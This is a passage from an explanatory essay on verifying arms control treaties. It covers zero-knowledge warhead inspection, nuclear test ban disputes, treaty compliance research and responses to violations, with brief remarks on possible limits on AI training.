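In June 2009, Russian scientists demonstrated it over three days at Sarov, a closed nuclear city. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the lights were correct every time. A source with 3.5 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium turned all three lights green. The machine also responded correctly to smaller sources, to plutonium with the wrong isotope ratio, and to a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The scientists had also made a 2-kilogram source with an isotope ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds, but the paper lists no measurement of it.

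The American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, where they followed events by telephone and watched a video each afternoon. To make sure the video was not an old recording, they asked the operators by phone to "smile and wave at the camera", and each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, to appear in that day's video. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge in *AVNG Authentication Features* that such measures add layers of confidence but never certainty.

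The demonstration showed that the machine could measure plutonium behind a barrier. It also showed the limits of attribute checks, because a 3.5-kilogram laboratory sample passed even though it was not part of a warhead. The operators only simulated a classified object, by filling in the grooves that marked a container as unclassified.

### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway tested whether a state without nuclear weapons could take part in such inspections. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others build a bomb, so Norwegian inspectors could not see a British design even if Britain were willing to show it. In a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspector.

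British and Norwegian scientists jointly designed a gamma-ray detector with an information barrier. It checked for plutonium and compared its isotopes with a declared threshold. For trials, they built a mock bomb called "Odin" with radioactive cobalt and sodium instead of plutonium, so that both teams could discuss every result openly. According to Yan and Glaser, the research had used only these stand-in gamma sources. The exercises therefore tested procedures and equipment design, but could not show how well the detector would work on a real weapon. Inspectors also can't tell from joint design alone whether the host has altered the finished machine.

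### A measurement that contains no secret

The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all, which they set out in *Nature* in 2014. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure from cryptography that convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. (Some researchers hope to use such proofs to check claims about AI training.)

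Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both cups hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. If each cup holds 30, she secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets and empties one cup into each. Bob counts 100 in each bucket. If one cup held 40, Alice could try to hide the difference by putting only 60 in its bucket. But if Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket, half the time he will find 90 in one and 110 in the other.

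For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The tubes contain no electronics for anyone to tamper with. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the steps, shown here with invented numbers for one detector position:

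1. Inspectors choose a reference warhead at random from a deployed missile. Both sides then keep track of it and the item to be tested, each in a sealed container.
2. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source, say 5,000.
3. The inspectors announce how they want the containers turned and where they want the detectors.
4. The host, working alone, calculates how many bubbles the neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add at each position. If the answer is 1,500, it exposes a pair of detectors in advance until each has about 3,500 bubbles, and covers them so that nobody can count.
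5. The inspectors decide at random which detector of the pair to put behind the reference warhead and which behind the test item.
6. The neutron beam adds about 1,500 bubbles to each detector, and the inspectors count about 5,000 in both.

The inspectors already knew the figure of 5,000, so they learn only that the two objects match. The random scatter around 5,000 must not reveal anything either. Such counts vary by roughly the square root of the expected number, or about 71 for 5,000. If the host preloaded exactly 3,500 bubbles, only the last 1,500 would vary, and inspectors could calculate the secret number from the smaller scatter of about 39. The preload therefore has to vary at random too. The variances then add up to 5,000 (3,500 + 1,500), and the scatter is about 71 whatever the warhead looks like inside.

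If a fake let through enough extra neutrons to add 250 bubbles to a detector, the count would be about 3.5 standard deviations too high. Chance produces a deviation that large in a single detector only about once in 2,500 measurements. But Glaser and colleagues simulated an array of 367 detectors, and with that many, at least one reading would be that far off by chance in about one in seven inspections of genuine items. Inspectors therefore need a test that combines many readings. In a simulation with only 1,000 expected bubbles per detector, Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten rings in a test object with lead. By combining readings from 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed the swap less than 1 per cent of the time, with a false alarm for 5 per cent of genuine items.

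A host could also prepare one detector to match the fake and the other to match the reference warhead. This works only if the inspectors happen to pair each detector with the item it was prepared for, which they do half the time. After five rounds with fresh detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32. A wrong pairing would also expose part of the secret image, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

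### The experiments so far

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea on an arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes instead of a warhead. They used seven detectors, each expected to register about 1,200 bubbles in total over ten exposures of about four minutes. Readings from a matching arrangement differed no more than chance would explain (P = 0.47), while those from three altered arrangements differed far more.

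Replacing a single steel cube with an aluminium one gave a much weaker result (P = 0.013). Inspectors who rejected only items with P below 0.01, to avoid false alarms, would have accepted this fake. Longer exposures or repeated tests should help, since four times as many bubbles make the same proportional difference twice as clear.

The noise in the experiment also still contained some information about the reference object. The preloads came from a limited number of measurements of that object, so part of the noise depended on it. Philippe and colleagues say the host could make this part as small as it likes by taking more measurements beforehand.

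Other researchers have looked for different physical signals. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulates a version with slower neutrons aimed at the weapon's nuclear material. The simulations distinguished objects such as hollow spheres, but the article does not determine how small differences between genuine objects would affect the results. Princeton University (2016) listed practical questions that the cube experiment did not answer, including how to safely aim a neutron beam at a real warhead.

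### What the critics found

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal in detail in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They consider the reference warhead its basic weakness. The protocol proves that objects are the same, but they could all be empty containers. Inspectors need at least one object they already trust, and it has to be available at every inspection. The reviewers saw no way to avoid this requirement. Taking a warhead from a deployed missile is a good solution only if inspectors can watch it continuously from then on.

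They also point out that honest mistakes can expose secrets. If the host places a warhead slightly off-centre, its internal edges show up as too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. If the neutron source fails, the inspectors see the bare preload, which is a negative image of the warhead. Even a test to show that the system rejects fakes would reveal sensitive information. While a computer can repeat a cryptographic proof many times in seconds, each neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours.

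One solution is to mix up the detectors before counting, so that inspectors see whether any reading is wrong but not where it came from. Another is to let the host look at the detectors first. To guard against the host changing a bad result, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests photographing the detectors before the host looks, without developing the film. If the host is satisfied, inspectors develop the film and compare it with the detectors. This protects against tampering, but a host that refuses to release a result could be hiding either a design secret or a fake warhead.

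Cryptography can also protect the declarations that accompany warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines American and Russian hash functions, which turn a record into a short code that changes if anyone edits the record. A state could hand over the codes now and reveal individual records later, when inspectors ask for them. Inspectors could then check that the state had not changed a record, but not that the record was true.

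### Managed access

A host can protect many secrets simply by covering an object or closing a door. Managed access means inspection rules that let the host shield unrelated secrets while still answering the inspector's question. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists methods for challenge inspections. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, which works like an information barrier.

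A host that hides something from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it does not violate the treaty. Suppose a company will not let inspectors see a new drug process. It could let them take a sample from the waste pipe and test it only for nerve agents and their traces. A negative result would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the company might have cleaned the pipe. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well governments would settle such disputes when one side suspects the other of cheating.

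### Counting neutrons under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's inspection protocol allowed radiation detectors, and American inspectors used them at Soviet bases to check that a closed canister held a permitted SS-25 rather than a banned SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the two missiles produced different patterns of neutrons around the canister. A neutron count reveals much less about a warhead than a detailed gamma-ray spectrum or an image, and both sides already knew how many warheads each missile carried.

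*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* presents the neutron check as a creative solution for missiles that were "externally identical". Their second stages in fact differed in length, but the check was useful at bases because the missiles stayed in their canisters. It was easier than authenticating a warhead because inspectors only had to tell two known missiles apart, and the Soviet Union had little reason to build a fake SS-25 warhead.

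### What inspectors learn anyway

No detector can hide where an inspection takes place. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* notes that a state that reveals where its bases are so that they can be monitored also gives its enemy a list of targets. Governments have sometimes accepted this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspectors also learn how many objects there are, how large the containers are and how quickly a plant works.

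Repeated measurements can reveal more than any single one. Suppose a slight misalignment adds 10 bubbles to the same detector at every inspection. Nobody would notice them in a single inspection, where the count has a scatter of 71. But the average of 450 inspections has a scatter of only about 3.3, so the extra 10 bubbles would stand out at 3 standard deviations. Marleau and colleagues warn that sensitive information could gradually leak this way even if every warhead passes. If the host kept all the results, inspectors could not average them, but they also could not check them later.

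A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal secret information. If inspectors knew that a component contained between 2 and 10 kilograms of plutonium and could choose a new threshold after each measurement, six answers would narrow its mass to a range of 125 grams. The two sides therefore have to fix the threshold in advance. Even then, inspectors can infer something about what the containers hold if the threshold was chosen to suit a particular stockpile, as the Trilateral experts expected it would have to be.

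## How much verification is enough, and who decides?

Every method of checking compliance with a treaty can miss a violation, so governments have to decide how large a risk they will accept. They have argued about this longest over nuclear tests. In October 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened formal talks on banning all tests, but negotiators did not finish a treaty to do so until 1996.

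### Three inspections or seven

The three governments stopped testing while they talked, with no inspectors to check. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). Observers outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the air or under water, but they could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* (March 1963), the United States maintained that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons, and therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors each year.

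In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union three. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. They renewed the offer in December 1962, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven.

A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. The Soviet side came away believing Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide agreed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then accepted the supposed offer, which President John F. Kennedy did not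 think he had made.

Khrushchev also proposed three unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", on Soviet soil. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that all three sites were outside the main earthquake zones. Stations there could detect more tremors but would do little to identify them as earthquakes. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations.

Daley argues that three inspections and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. A calculation with invented numbers shows why seismology could not have settled the choice between them. Suppose that 70 tremors a year remain unexplained, one of them is a hidden test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 4 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. Three would deter a government only if it considered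 exposure at least about 22 times as bad as a successful test was good, and seven only if it considered exposure at least about nine times as bad. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but seismology could not show how much Soviet leaders feared exposure.

The Soviet number had even less to do with seismology. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in January 1963 that he considered inspections unnecessary and offered two or three only to reach an agreement. Krass (1985) describes a deeper difference in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* Americans saw a promise to disarm without controls as an empty gesture, while the Soviet government saw controls without disarmament as espionage.

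There is some evidence that the number of inspections was not the real obstacle by then. In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors took a new proposal to Khrushchev. According to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, unnamed sources told the press that the proposal spread 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. If the sources were right, the two sides were within about two inspections a year of each other. Yet when the final talks opened in Moscow on July 15, Khrushchev said he would allow none.

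The negotiators turned instead to an American and British draft from August 1962, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. According to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), it also spared the Western governments from accepting a ban they could not check, which they feared would set a bad precedent. The three governments signed the treaty on August 5, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. That month, American officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests.

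The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found no decline in the number of tests over the quarter-century after the treaty.

### Two readings of the same physics

The main technical argument against a complete ban on nuclear tests was that a state might hide a test through cavity decoupling, which muffles the explosion in a large underground chamber. Nobody knew how well a state could do this in secret. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that decoupling weakened low-frequency vibrations by a factor of about 70, but high-frequency ones probably by a factor of only 7 to 10. It considered decoupling impractical above 10 kilotons but feasible in salt for smaller explosions.

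Experts disagreed about the smallest test that a good network inside the Soviet Union could reliably monitor, with estimates ranging from 1 to 10 kilotons. They disagreed partly about seismology and partly about which inspection rights a treaty could secure. They also disagreed about the non-scientific question of how sure the United States had to be that Moscow would not risk a test.

Opponents of a ban stressed that some small tests might always escape detection. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called a verifiable complete ban "a contradiction in terms". Livermore had an interest in the dispute because a ban would have ended its own tests. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to muffle a test without getting caught. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, supporters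 also doubted that such small tests would matter militarily, while opponents thought the tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage.

Gallagher, who studied the test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, argues that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. The measurable limits of instruments narrow the range of reasonable opinion, but political leaders decide within that range how much risk is tolerable. People who oppose a treaty for other reasons can always point to the risk that remains, so better instruments don't end the argument. A stable agreement needs a coalition, both within and between governments, that accepts the same remaining risk. Gallagher finds that the assumptions about verification that dominated American policy made such coalitions harder to build.

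The science still ruled out some positions. By 1988 virtually all experts agreed that the United States could monitor Soviet nuclear tests above 10 kilotons, even if the Soviet Union tried to hide them. But some demands for more certainty were made in good faith. Someone who believed that a few one-kiloton tests could produce an important new weapon had good reason to want stricter verification than someone who did not.

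### Three standards

Governments have used at least three standards for deciding whether verification is good enough, including near-certain detection and "adequate" verification. Near-certain detection, the strictest, requires monitors to catch practically any violation. Adequate verification, the American requirement in the 1970s, tolerates some undetected cheating if the treaty is still worth having.

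The third standard is detection in time to respond. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, used it in the 1980s to define "effective verification" as the United States being able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that monitors should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate danger, as Ford (2010) recounts in *The New Atlantis*.

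People used these labels inconsistently. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes "effective" as a stricter test than "adequate" and takes it to mean emphasizing on-site inspection. Nitze's definition does not mention inspectors, and satellites or seismometers could satisfy it if they gave enough warning.

The same detection rate can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose monitors have a 40 per cent chance of detecting each hidden test, and a rival needs six tests to develop a new warhead.

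| Standard | Requirement | Result with a 40 per cent detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near-certain detection | 95 per cent chance of detecting each test | Fails: 40 per cent |
| Adequate verification | A treaty worth 10 must outweigh missed tests that cost 2 each | Passes: 6 × 0.6 × 2 = 7.2 |
| Timely detection, slow response | 90 per cent chance of a warning by the third test | Fails: 1 − 0.6³ = 78 per cent |
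| Timely detection, fast response | 90 per cent chance of a warning by the fifth test | Passes: 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92 per cent |

A government can therefore meet the third standard by preparing a faster response as well as by buying better sensors. Someone who thought the treaty was worth only 5 would reject it under the second standard without disputing any of the seismology. The last two rows also hold only if each test has an independent chance of being detected. A hiding method that evades the sensors once will probably do so again, so the true chance of a warning would be lower.

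Daley expects the same dispute over limits on AI training. Governments would have to agree on the size of hidden training run that monitors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly.

### The 150-kiloton dispute

The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests in the 1974 treaty was a political choice. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits.

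American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from their seismic waves, with an uncertainty of a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this good enough. They reasoned that the United States would notice repeated cheating, and that a single missed violation would bring the Soviet Union little advantage.

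The Reagan administration disagreed, and in 1987 a Defense Department witness told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and that the chance of three such tests all doing so was one in 64,000.

That reply is correct for random errors, but even a reading above 150 kilotons would help a cheater if it were close enough to leave doubt. With the same uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test would measure below 200 kilotons about one time in eight. A systematic error would be more useful to a cheater, because it shifts every measurement in the same direction.

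The largest systematic error made Soviet tests look too big. Hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves, while the colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well. Analysts had built their formula on tests in Nevada and the Sahara, so it overestimated Soviet explosions. They had known about the problem since the 1960s, when the formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

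In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that a correction was needed but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Through much of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Yet only about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit, and the same methods put about as many American tests above it.

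The Defense Department argued for a stricter standard on the grounds that newer Soviet warheads were smaller than those of 1974, so an illegal test of 300 to 450 kilotons would now be more useful. But the administration demanded accuracy within a factor of 1.3, exactly what it claimed for its preferred on-site method, CORRTEX. Technicians using CORRTEX lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic measurements could be about as accurate.

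Van der Vink and Paine think officials used the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. They were not neutral, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was monitoring tests with Soviet scientists. But Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official, gave a similar account in 1988, writing that some officials regarded CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues" because time spent on a method that could not detect secret tests would delay a complete ban.

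### Measuring together

On July 22, 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which scientists from rival countries studied how to cooperate to detect seismic events (Console, *The GSE Story*). The group designed a system for exchanging seismic data and tried it out in 1984, then in two larger trials in the 1990s. It could keep working while governments disagreed about a test ban because its task was to design a network, not to decide whether the network was good enough. Its design became the basis for the seismic part of the test ban's International Monitoring System.

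On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site. American and Soviet scientists would run them jointly and publish the data. The stations in Kazakhstan began work during a Soviet pause in testing, so at first they had no Soviet nuclear explosions to measure. But the project also included chemical explosions of known size, and one station clearly recorded a 0.01-kiloton blast from 255 kilometres away.

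This showed that small explosions could be detected from inside the Soviet Union and that the Soviet government would admit foreign instruments, but it could not show how well a network would detect muffled tests across the whole country. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger programme with the Academy, with plans for about 20 stations.

The two governments then measured each other's bombs in the Joint Verification Experiments, one in Nevada on August 17, 1988 and one in Kazakhstan on September 14. In Nevada, according to a press report that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. Soviet seismologists, measuring from a distance, got 140. American officials said the test was clearly below the limit. If they were right, the CORRTEX readings were within its stated margin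 of error, but the method could still make a legal test look illegal, just as seismology could.

The experiments helped more by calibrating the seismic measurements. Once American analysts had on-site measurements, better methods and more knowledge of Soviet geology, they lowered their estimates of the yields of past Soviet tests. In September 1990, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* ruled out any major Soviet violation but did not rule out a few slight ones.

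New rules, signed in June 1990, allowed on-site inspection of tests above 35 kilotons and on-site measurement of those above 50. The committee judged this sufficient, even though the Soviet Union could still slightly exceed the 150-kiloton limit without the United States being certain, because such violations seemed unimportant. It had asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff how much cheating would matter militarily, and American experts could think of no reason why Moscow would want such small violations. A 300-kiloton test muffled enough to avoid inspection would have required years of secret digging and a cavity costing hundreds of millions of dollars. On September 25 the Senate approved the treaty unanimously, sixteen years after Nixon had signed it.

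### Did shared measurement cause agreement?

The timing suggests that political change came first. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, nine months before it agreed to the joint stations. Washington also passed up chances to collect data. In 1979 it proposed a station at Obninsk, near Moscow, but decided not to supply the equipment after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal for 12 stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists had no data from there.

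Once both governments were willing, measurement helped by correcting the estimates behind the accusations of Soviet cheating and giving senators a basis for approving the treaty. But relations between the two countries were also improving, so the unanimous vote does not show how much the data contributed.

The Group of Scientific Experts worked for two decades before governments completed a full test ban in 1996. By then the Cold War was over, and Russia, France and the United States had paused testing. Negotiators had a tested design ready when the political opening came, though the group did not create that opening. Ola Dahlman, who once chaired the group, quotes a stronger claim by Britain's Royal Society, that scientific cooperation could "catalyze the political conditions" for disarmament by building trust. The test ban record supports the case for early technical work better than it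 supports this claim.

Later checks suggest that seismologists could detect more than the public debate implied. After the Cold War, researchers compared the records of NORSAR, a seismic array in Norway, with American and Soviet lists of tests and found that the array had recorded every test on them, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. This is reassuring about ordinary tests, but less so about tests that a government had muffled or left off its list.

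Better monitoring did not settle the argument over a complete ban on nuclear tests either. The US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in October 1999, after a debate in which senators questioned whether anyone could verify it and how much harm undetected cheating might do, as Pierce Corden recounts. In November 2025 the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee backed President Trump's claim that Russia and China had tested in secret, according to press reports cited in *Proceedings December 2025* (2026). A lack of seismic detections cannot refute such a claim on its own, because any network has a size below which it cannot reliably identify an explosion.

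## Have arms control treaties worked, and what happens when a state cheats?

States keep most of the arms control treaties they sign, but this does not prove that the treaties change their behavior, because states tend to sign limits they already meant to observe. Researchers can only estimate a treaty's effect, since they cannot observe how its members would have behaved without it.

States can also comply with a treaty that fails to achieve its purpose. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention. Its members stayed within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

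### Do states comply because treaties ask little of them?

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, argue that states often break treaties without deciding to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or skill to comply, or economic and social conditions may change. Scholars call this the managerial view because it treats a violation as a problem for the parties to solve together. Their remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. They see little place for retaliation, since punishing a minor violation can set off reprisals that do more harm than the violation did. They also think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, which depends on what the treaty is meant to protect.

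Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agree that compliance is generally good and strong enforcement is rare, but doubt that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms orchestras. She attends concerts in a district that cut them by 75 per cent and in one that did not. She counts few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music.

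Governments choose their treaties as orchestras choose their music. Downs and colleagues therefore want to compare treaties by "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Their model concerns tariffs, but the reasoning also applies to weapons. If the other side punishes cheating by suspending the agreement for T periods, a simplified version of their condition for deterring a cheater is

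G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Here G is what the cheater gains before the suspension, L is what it loses in each period of suspension, and δ is again the weight it gives to the next period. With δ at 0.95, the value Downs and colleagues use, a two-period suspension deters any gain up to 1.85 times L, and a permanent one deters any gain up to 19 times L. A deeper treaty increases both G and L, but G grows faster, so the punishment has to be longer. In their example, both countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of punishment can support a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

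Much of the arms control record fits this argument. SALT I's freeze on land-based launchers let both sides add missiles on submarines. SALT II would have let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow 40 per cent by 1985. Neither treaty required either government to give up much that it had planned.

The INF Treaty and START I required real cuts. START I reduced long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and the warheads on them by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues hesitate to call these treaties deep, because the Soviet political system was changing and the Soviet Union's earlier behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would have done without them. Their hesitation is reasonable for START I, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but less convincing for the INF Treaty, signed four years before START I. If every deep treaty counts as the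 result of an earlier political change, the argument becomes as hard to refute as Gray's paradox.

Downs and colleagues use the Washington naval treaty as their example of an ambitious agreement with many violations, but some of their evidence is weak. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced about 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000. The US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, so the dispute was partly about the treaty's wording, as the managerial view would predict. Downs and colleagues also list the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice as heavy as announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* is better evidence, because it exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

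Both sides of this debate are probably right about different violations. A government that lacks the money to dismantle its weapons needs help, and punishing it would only make compliance harder. But technical assistance will not stop a government that hides weapons to gain an advantage. We can therefore infer little from high compliance with undemanding treaties about how states would behave under a treaty that required them to give up something they valued.

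### Has the NPT stopped states from building nuclear weapons?

The NPT has had so many members for so many years that researchers have tried to measure its effect statistically. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 13 such studies published by 2016. Six found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

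A simple comparison of members and non-members can make an ineffective treaty look effective. Suppose that 80 of 100 states don't want nuclear weapons, and all 80 join the treaty. Of the 20 that do want them, 10 join and 10 stay out, and half of each group starts a weapons programme. The treaty has had no effect, yet 5 of its 90 members (6 per cent) have programmes, compared with 5 of the 10 non-members (50 per cent).

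The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT. They then paired observations, each covering one country in one year, that were similar in that likelihood and other characteristics but differed in NPT membership. In the invented example, this would mean comparing only the 20 states that wanted the bomb, and the false effect would disappear.

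According to one estimate, a state outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

This is a large effect, but the method can only match countries on what researchers can observe, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it. If the members in the sample were less interested in nuclear weapons than their matched non-members, the estimate overstates the treaty's effect. CSIS notes that this hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result. A much smaller difference could still exaggerate the effect.

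The data are also limited, because few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about when some of those programmes began and ended, and with so few cases, reclassifying a handful can change the findings. The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of American pressure. South Korea, for example, ratified the NPT in 1975 while Washington was pressing it to give up a weapons programme. CSIS suggests that the question may have no statistical answer, because nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random.

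The historical cases suggest at least one way treaty membership could matter. A new leader who wants the bomb may inherit a treaty that an earlier government signed. Leaving the treaty, expelling its inspectors or getting caught by them would alert other countries. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is true but narrow, since North Korea separated plutonium while it was a member and Iraq came close to a bomb.

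Later work has tried to measure governments' intentions better, for example by counting the other nonproliferation agreements a country joins. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, calls the regime's success "surprising". The NPT has probably reduced the number of weapons programmes, but the estimate of nearly six to one is too fragile to take literally.

### The destruction of chemical weapons

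The clearest physical result of arms control is the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Eight countries declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia, which had about 40,000 tonnes, finished destroying its stockpile in 2017, and the United States, which had almost 28,000, finished in July 2023. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction.

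The selection problem applies here too. In 1985, eight years before governments signed the convention, the US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, partly because the weapons were old and some were leaking. Much of the stockpile would probably have been destroyed without the convention. The convention made the destruction complete and let other countries check it. It also committed Russia to a very expensive programme when its government had little money and depended partly on foreign aid to pay for it.

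Both countries missed the convention's 2007 deadline and the 2012 limit on extensions. When it became clear that Libya, Russia and the United States would miss the 2012 date, the other members agreed over Iran's objection to let them continue, with more reporting and new target dates. This is the managerial approach at its most successful, since the delays came from cost, safety rules and local opposition to incinerators, and sanctions would not have sped up the work.

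### After detection, what?

In 1960 and 1961 Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later ran the American arms control agency, complained that the test ban debate was almost entirely about detection. A state deciding whether to cheat, for example by hiding weapons, also considers what will happen if it gets caught. It may expect to talk its way out, or to tolerate the other side's response.

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, considered four kinds of reaction to a violation: world opinion, the injured country's political response, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the treaty, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts Iklé's argument that restoring the balance is also a weak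 deterrent, because the cheater gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does.

The inspection game leads to the same conclusion, because the less a cheater loses when caught, the more certain detection has to be to deter cheating. If a cheater gains 10 by going undetected and the only response is to restore the balance, it loses nothing when caught, so detection has to be certain. If it loses 15 when caught, a 40 per cent chance of detection is enough. But punishment also hurts the country that imposes it. Iklé wrote that this country must be ready for a "double sacrifice" of higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

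Governments can also do nothing, accommodate the violator, renegotiate, apply diplomatic pressure or sanctions, break another limit in return, or threaten or use force (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021). Roberts adds that a joint response is harder to organise when a treaty has many members, because a violation may threaten only a few of them. In the 1990s, for example, Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq.

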